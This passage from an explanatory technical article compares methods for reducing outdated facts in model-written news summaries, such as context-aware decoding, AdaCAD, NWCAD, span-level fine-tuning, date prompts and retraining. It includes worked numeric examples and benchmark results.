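The number a sets the strength of the correction, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. The model then converts the combined scores into probabilities as usual.

In the invented log-odds example, "Vice President" led "President" by 2.5 without the article and by 0.5 with it. Log-odds are differences between logits, so the new lead for "Vice President" is (1 + a) × 0.5 − a × 2.5, or 0.5 − 2a. "President" is ahead when a is above 0.25.

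| a | Lead of "Vice President" | Probability of "Vice President" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 |

Shi and colleagues used a = 0.5 for summaries. They also had the model sample each word according to its probability instead of always choosing the most probable one. With these settings, the outdated title in this example would still appear 38% of the time.

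The example also favors the method because the summary already contains "Joe Biden" when the model chooses the title. Both runs include the association between Biden and his old office, so the method can subtract it. But PEGASUS wrote the title before the name. At the start of a summary, the run without the source has no mention of Biden, so the association appears only in the run with the source, and the method treats it as information from the article.

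Context-aware decoding can make an outdated hallucination more likely. Suppose that, without an article, the logit for "President" at the start of a summary is 1 higher than the logit for "Vice", since many news summaries begin with "President". An article that repeatedly mentions Biden makes his old title more likely and puts "Vice" ahead by 0.5. With a = 0.5, context-aware decoding increases that lead to 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25, which raises the probability of "Vice" from 0.62 to 0.78.

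The same thing could happen in Xu and Durrett's test, where the word "minister" in the source was enough to make "Cameron" likely after "David". The method doesn't show whether the model copied a name from the source or generated it because the source contained related words.

**Results on summaries.** Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding with eight models on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and all eight improved on both datasets. With LLaMA 30B, a 2023 model from Meta, the score on FactKB, an automatic faithfulness checker, rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on CNN/DailyMail and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSum. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (Xu, 2023) repeated the test with eight models, most of them not in the first test. FactKB scores rose for six of them on CNN/DailyMail and for all eight on XSum, though one gained only 0.1 points.

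Both studies compared the method with random sampling, which is a weak baseline. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) found that always taking the most probable word worked better on CNN/DailyMail, and used that as its baseline. Against that baseline, context-aware decoding with Llama 3 70B slightly lowered scores on AlignScore, another automatic measure of faithfulness, from 91.4 to 91.0 on CNN/DailyMail and from 85.3 to 84.3 on XSum. It raised the score from 76.7 to 83.9 on TofuEval, a set of summaries of dialogue on a chosen topic. Some of the original gain on news may therefore have come from undoing the effects of random sampling.

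XSum and CNN/DailyMail are also poor tests of outdated facts because, as Wang and colleagues note, language models have already trained on many of their articles.

Shi and colleagues tested knowledge conflicts only in question answering and in completing proverbs with the wrong ending. Their method raised LLaMA 30B's accuracy from 9.6% to 37.7% on Longpre and colleagues' questions with swapped names. Their opening example uses a fact that had really changed. Given a passage listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, LLaMA still answered that the country had won two. They did not measure how often the method corrects such errors in summaries.

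### What the correction costs

The second run makes decoding slower. On CNN/DailyMail, Xu measured 0.042 seconds per token with ordinary decoding and 0.077 with context-aware decoding. Computation increases proportionally less than time, because the second run does not process the article. Running both at once would save time but use more memory.

A stronger correction can also make the text worse. In Xu's tests on summaries that answer a question, raising a from 0 to 0.5 increased the average FactKB score on medical questions from 89.1 to 93.3 but lowered ROUGE-L from 24.0 to 23.1. Xu suspects that staying too close to the source makes it harder to match the reference summaries, which are highly abstractive.

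A more serious problem is that context-aware decoding penalizes stored knowledge even when it is right. Wang and colleagues wrote answers from Llama 3 70B's memory into the passages, so that the passages matched its stored knowledge. With a = 1, the method reduced accuracy on these questions from 88.2% to 64.0%.

This can even produce the wrong office-holder in a summary of an older article. Suppose a 2015 article about Vice President Biden quotes President Obama so often that it reduces the lead of "Vice President" over "President" from 2.5 to 1. Ordinary decoding still gets Biden's title right. With a = 1, the combined lead is 2 × 1 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the summary calls Biden "President" six years before he took that office.

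Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, give a real example of a similar error. They asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and supplied a passage naming Michael Gambon. Under ordinary decoding, the model answered correctly with or without the passage. Context-aware decoding and two of its successors changed the answer to Richard Harris, the actor Gambon had replaced.

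In a summary, the method would also discourage useful additions, such as Juncker's title when the article calls him only "Mr Juncker".

### Adjusting the correction for each word

AdaCAD replaces the fixed a with a new value for every word. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two runs' probabilities, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. The correction should therefore be strong when the source and memory conflict and weak when they agree.

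With Llama 3 70B, AdaCAD had higher AlignScores than both ordinary and context-aware decoding:

| Decoding method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.44 | 85.28 | 76.66 |
| Context-aware | 91.01 | 84.34 | 83.93 |
| AdaCAD | 94.97 | 85.81 | 85.07 |

The gain on XSum, the dataset most closely associated with outdated facts, is only half a point. On TofuEval, AdaCAD gained 14.6 points over ordinary decoding on topics marginal to the conversation and 6.4 points on main topics.

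The divergence between the two runs can understate the conflict. In the first Biden example, "Vice President" has a probability of 0.92 without the article and 0.62 with it. If these two titles are the only options, the divergence is only 0.10, because the old title is more likely in both runs. With a = 0.10, "Vice President" keeps a lead of 0.3, and the error remains. AdaCAD therefore applies the weakest correction when the source has had little effect on the model's output.

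Wang and colleagues noticed that the divergence tends to be low at the start of longer texts, and set a minimum of 0.3 for summaries. That minimum would be just enough here, since 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 is −0.1. If the article's effect were slightly weaker, the old title would still rank first.

Tao and Agrawal's method, NWCAD, does more to protect stored knowledge. If the runs with and without the source are similar and the run without it is confident, NWCAD ignores the source for that word. Otherwise, it uses the run with the source if that run is reasonably confident, and a contrastive method if it isn't. The contrastive method accounted for only 1% to 2% of the words, which suggests that choosing between the two runs matters more than blending them. NWCAD had the best TofuEval scores for all three open models in the study.

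For outdated titles, however, this rule could be harmful, because it keeps a confident prediction from the model's memory even when that prediction is out of date. With the published settings, NWCAD ignores the source if the divergence is at most 0.3 and the most probable word without the source leads the next by at least 0.30. The Biden example meets both conditions, so NWCAD would write "Vice President". It would do the same even if the article raised the probability of "President" to 0.62, because the divergence would still be only about 0.26. Ordinary decoding would correctly write "President" in that case.

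In *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small classifier to predict from the model's attention weights whether the passage conflicts with the model's memory. The model decodes as usual unless the classifier predicts a conflict, in which case the model applies a correction whose strength also depends on the attention weights.

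With Llama 2 7B, this raised average accuracy over six question sets from 56.9% to 71.4%, while AdaCAD reached 64.1%. It took 0.96 seconds per question, compared with 0.52 for AdaCAD. The classifier also needs labeled examples of conflicts, and accuracy usually fell by 1 to 4 points when the training and test questions came from different sets.

Zhou and colleagues wanted to simulate frequently updated knowledge. They created conflicts by replacing a fact from Wikidata with a similar false one and having a language model write a passage about the false fact. However, the replacement did not have to be newer than the original, and they did not test summaries.

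All these methods require the model's scores for possible next words both with and without the source. Developers can get these scores from an open model, but many commercial models do not provide them, as Wang and colleagues, and Tao and Agrawal, point out. A newspaper that uses such a model would have to rely on other measures, such as telling it to use only the article.

### Training on marked errors

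In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) criticize methods like CLIFF for learning from artificial errors, which often differ from the mistakes models make. They also object to treating a whole summary as bad when only a few words are wrong. In "Vice President Joe Biden has signed executive orders", for example, only "Vice" needs correcting.

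They had four small open models summarize news articles and conversations, and GPT-4o marked any words that the source did not support. This produced about 112,000 training summaries. They then tried three ways of using the marked words:

- Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step for those words, so the model becomes less likely to write them. It helped only slightly, and giving it more weight could destroy the model's ability to write coherent text.
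- Unlikelihood training adds a loss of −ln(1 − p) for each marked word, where p is the probability the model gave it. The loss is 2.3 when p is 0.9 but only 0.01 when p is 0.01, so training concentrates on errors the model is likely to repeat. This method was the most stable.
- Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It adds part of the first copy's change in weights to the original model and subtracts part of the second's.

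Compared with a baseline fine-tuned only on the faithful summaries, task vector negation raised Llama 3.1 8B's AlignScore (0 to 1 here) from 0.900 to 0.924 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.906 to 0.935 on XSum. Fine-tuning happens once, so it does not slow down each summary as a second run does.

These results do not show whether the model would write fewer outdated titles. The news articles came from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, so they are years older than the models. A 2024 model that relies on memory when summarizing a 2015 article is more likely to add something too new than too old. The training examples therefore probably contained few outdated titles, although a model that learned to avoid unsupported additions in general might avoid these too.

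GPT-4o's labels could also be wrong, since Huang and colleagues did not check them thoroughly and leave this to future work. Training against outdated facts specifically would require summaries of articles newer than the model's training text, and a labeler that does not share the model's outdated knowledge. *ParamMute* and the rebuilt preference data for Tulu 3 target conflicts more directly, but they too relied on altered or invented facts.

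### Adding the date

A summarizer usually isn't told when an article was published. *Time-aware Prompting for Text Generation* (Cao and Wang, 2022) fine-tuned BART with a sentence such as "Today is 18 January 2015." in front of each article. On XSum, this raised ROUGE-1 from 45.23 to 45.63, but an automatic faithfulness score barely changed, from 47.73 to 47.76.

The date did influence what the model wrote about time. In February 2017, the BBC reported a quarterly loss at News Corp. Without a date, BART dated the loss to "the first three months of the year", which had not yet ended. With the correct date, it wrote "the three months to December". But when Cao and Wang changed the date to 9 March, it again wrote "the first three months of the year", failing to account for the fact that companies report a quarter only after it ends.

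Cao and Wang also tested the model on text from after the training period, but the task was to write Wikipedia biographies from a table of facts about each person. They did not test news summaries with outdated facts.

A date can bring out a newer fact only if the model has learned it. PEGASUS's training text covered both David Cameron and Theresa May as prime minister, so a date could in principle have made it less likely to name Cameron. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* found that in question answering, a date often brought out a newer answer that the model had already learned. A date could not have given PEGASUS the fact that Biden would become president in 2021. At most, it might have made the model rely on the article over its memory, but nobody seems to have tested this.

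### Newer training data

Retraining on newer text is the most obvious remedy, and it corrects particular facts. But an office can change hands the day after the new training text ends. When Friedrich Merz replaced Olaf Scholz in May 2025, a model with a 2024 cutoff was out of date about the German chancellor, as PEGASUS had been about Biden.

A simple calculation shows what more frequent retraining can achieve. Suppose that office-holders serve for four years on average and are equally likely to leave at any time. The chance that an office has changed hands within g years of the cutoff is then

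1 − e^(−g/4)

This is about 39% after two years, 22% after one year and 12% after six months. Retraining reduces the number of articles that conflict with the model's knowledge, but the number reaches zero only if the model has already learned everything in today's news. Retraining also doesn't make the model follow an article that does conflict.

New text also doesn't erase old associations, as PEGASUS's error about Cameron shows. Replacing the fine-tuning articles as well should help, since a model can learn the same associations from them.

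Because retraining is expensive, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) investigated in *Temporal Generalization* whether older versions of a model could be used to predict a better future one. In one test, they used T5 to summarize news articles from NewsRoom, a large collection of articles and summaries. They updated the model monthly and tested each version on the following 12 months. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the reference summary a higher probability. A model last trained in January 2012 eventually had about 30% higher perplexity than one they kept updating.

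They tried three ways of improving on the latest version without any newer data. The first averaged its weights with those of earlier versions, and the second multiplied all its weights by a number no greater than 1. The third assumed that the weights would keep changing in the same direction:

predicted weights = latest weights + s × (latest weights − previous weights)

Here s is the step size, and the versions are one month apart. Even when Madaan and colleagues chose s using future data, which would be impossible in practice, the best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative. A negative value means moving back towards the previous version worked better than moving forward.

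Shrinking the weights slightly reduced perplexity on news summarization, but did worse on several other tasks, such as classifying news stories and photographs. *Temporal Generalization* (ICLR 2026) concludes that no method consistently beat using the latest model.

Perplexity does not measure outdated facts, but a method like this is unlikely to supply new ones anyway. The difference between a model's weights in November and December 2019 might reflect a trend in vocabulary or style, but it can't contain the result of the 2020 election.

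### The methods compared

The table covers the methods tested on summaries and the decoding method tested only on questions. "Not measured" means the studies did not count superseded facts in summaries.

| Method | What it changes | Test material | Effect on outdated facts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIFF | Training, using corrupted summaries | TempoSum | BBC: 39.81% to 25.00%. CNN: 3.94% to 6.30%, possibly chance | Extra training; no benefit on CNN |
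| ENT | Training data and copying of names | TempoSum | BBC: 39.81% to 44.44%. CNN: no change | Many more hallucinations of other kinds on CNN |
| Context-aware decoding | Word choice, with a fixed correction | News, dialogue and question-focused summaries; questions | Not measured | Second run for each word; loss of correct knowledge |
| AdaCAD | Word choice, with a variable correction | News and dialogue summaries; questions | Not measured | Second run; weak correction if the model ignores the source |
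| NWCAD | Choice between the runs with and without the source | Dialogue summaries; questions | Not measured | Second run; may protect outdated knowledge |
| Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding | Word choice, if a classifier predicts a conflict | Questions only | Not measured | Labeled conflicts; nearly twice AdaCAD's time |
| Span-level fine-tuning | Training, using marked errors | News and dialogue summaries | Not measured | Labeling and extra training |
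| Date in the prompt | Input to the model | XSum; other writing tasks | Not measured | Needs a reliable date; cannot supply facts the model never learned |
| Monthly updates | Training data | NewsRoom | Not measured | Repeated training; a new gap after each cutoff |
| Averaging, shrinking or extrapolating weights | Weights of the latest model | NewsRoom; other tasks | Not measured | Little computation, but no consistent benefit |
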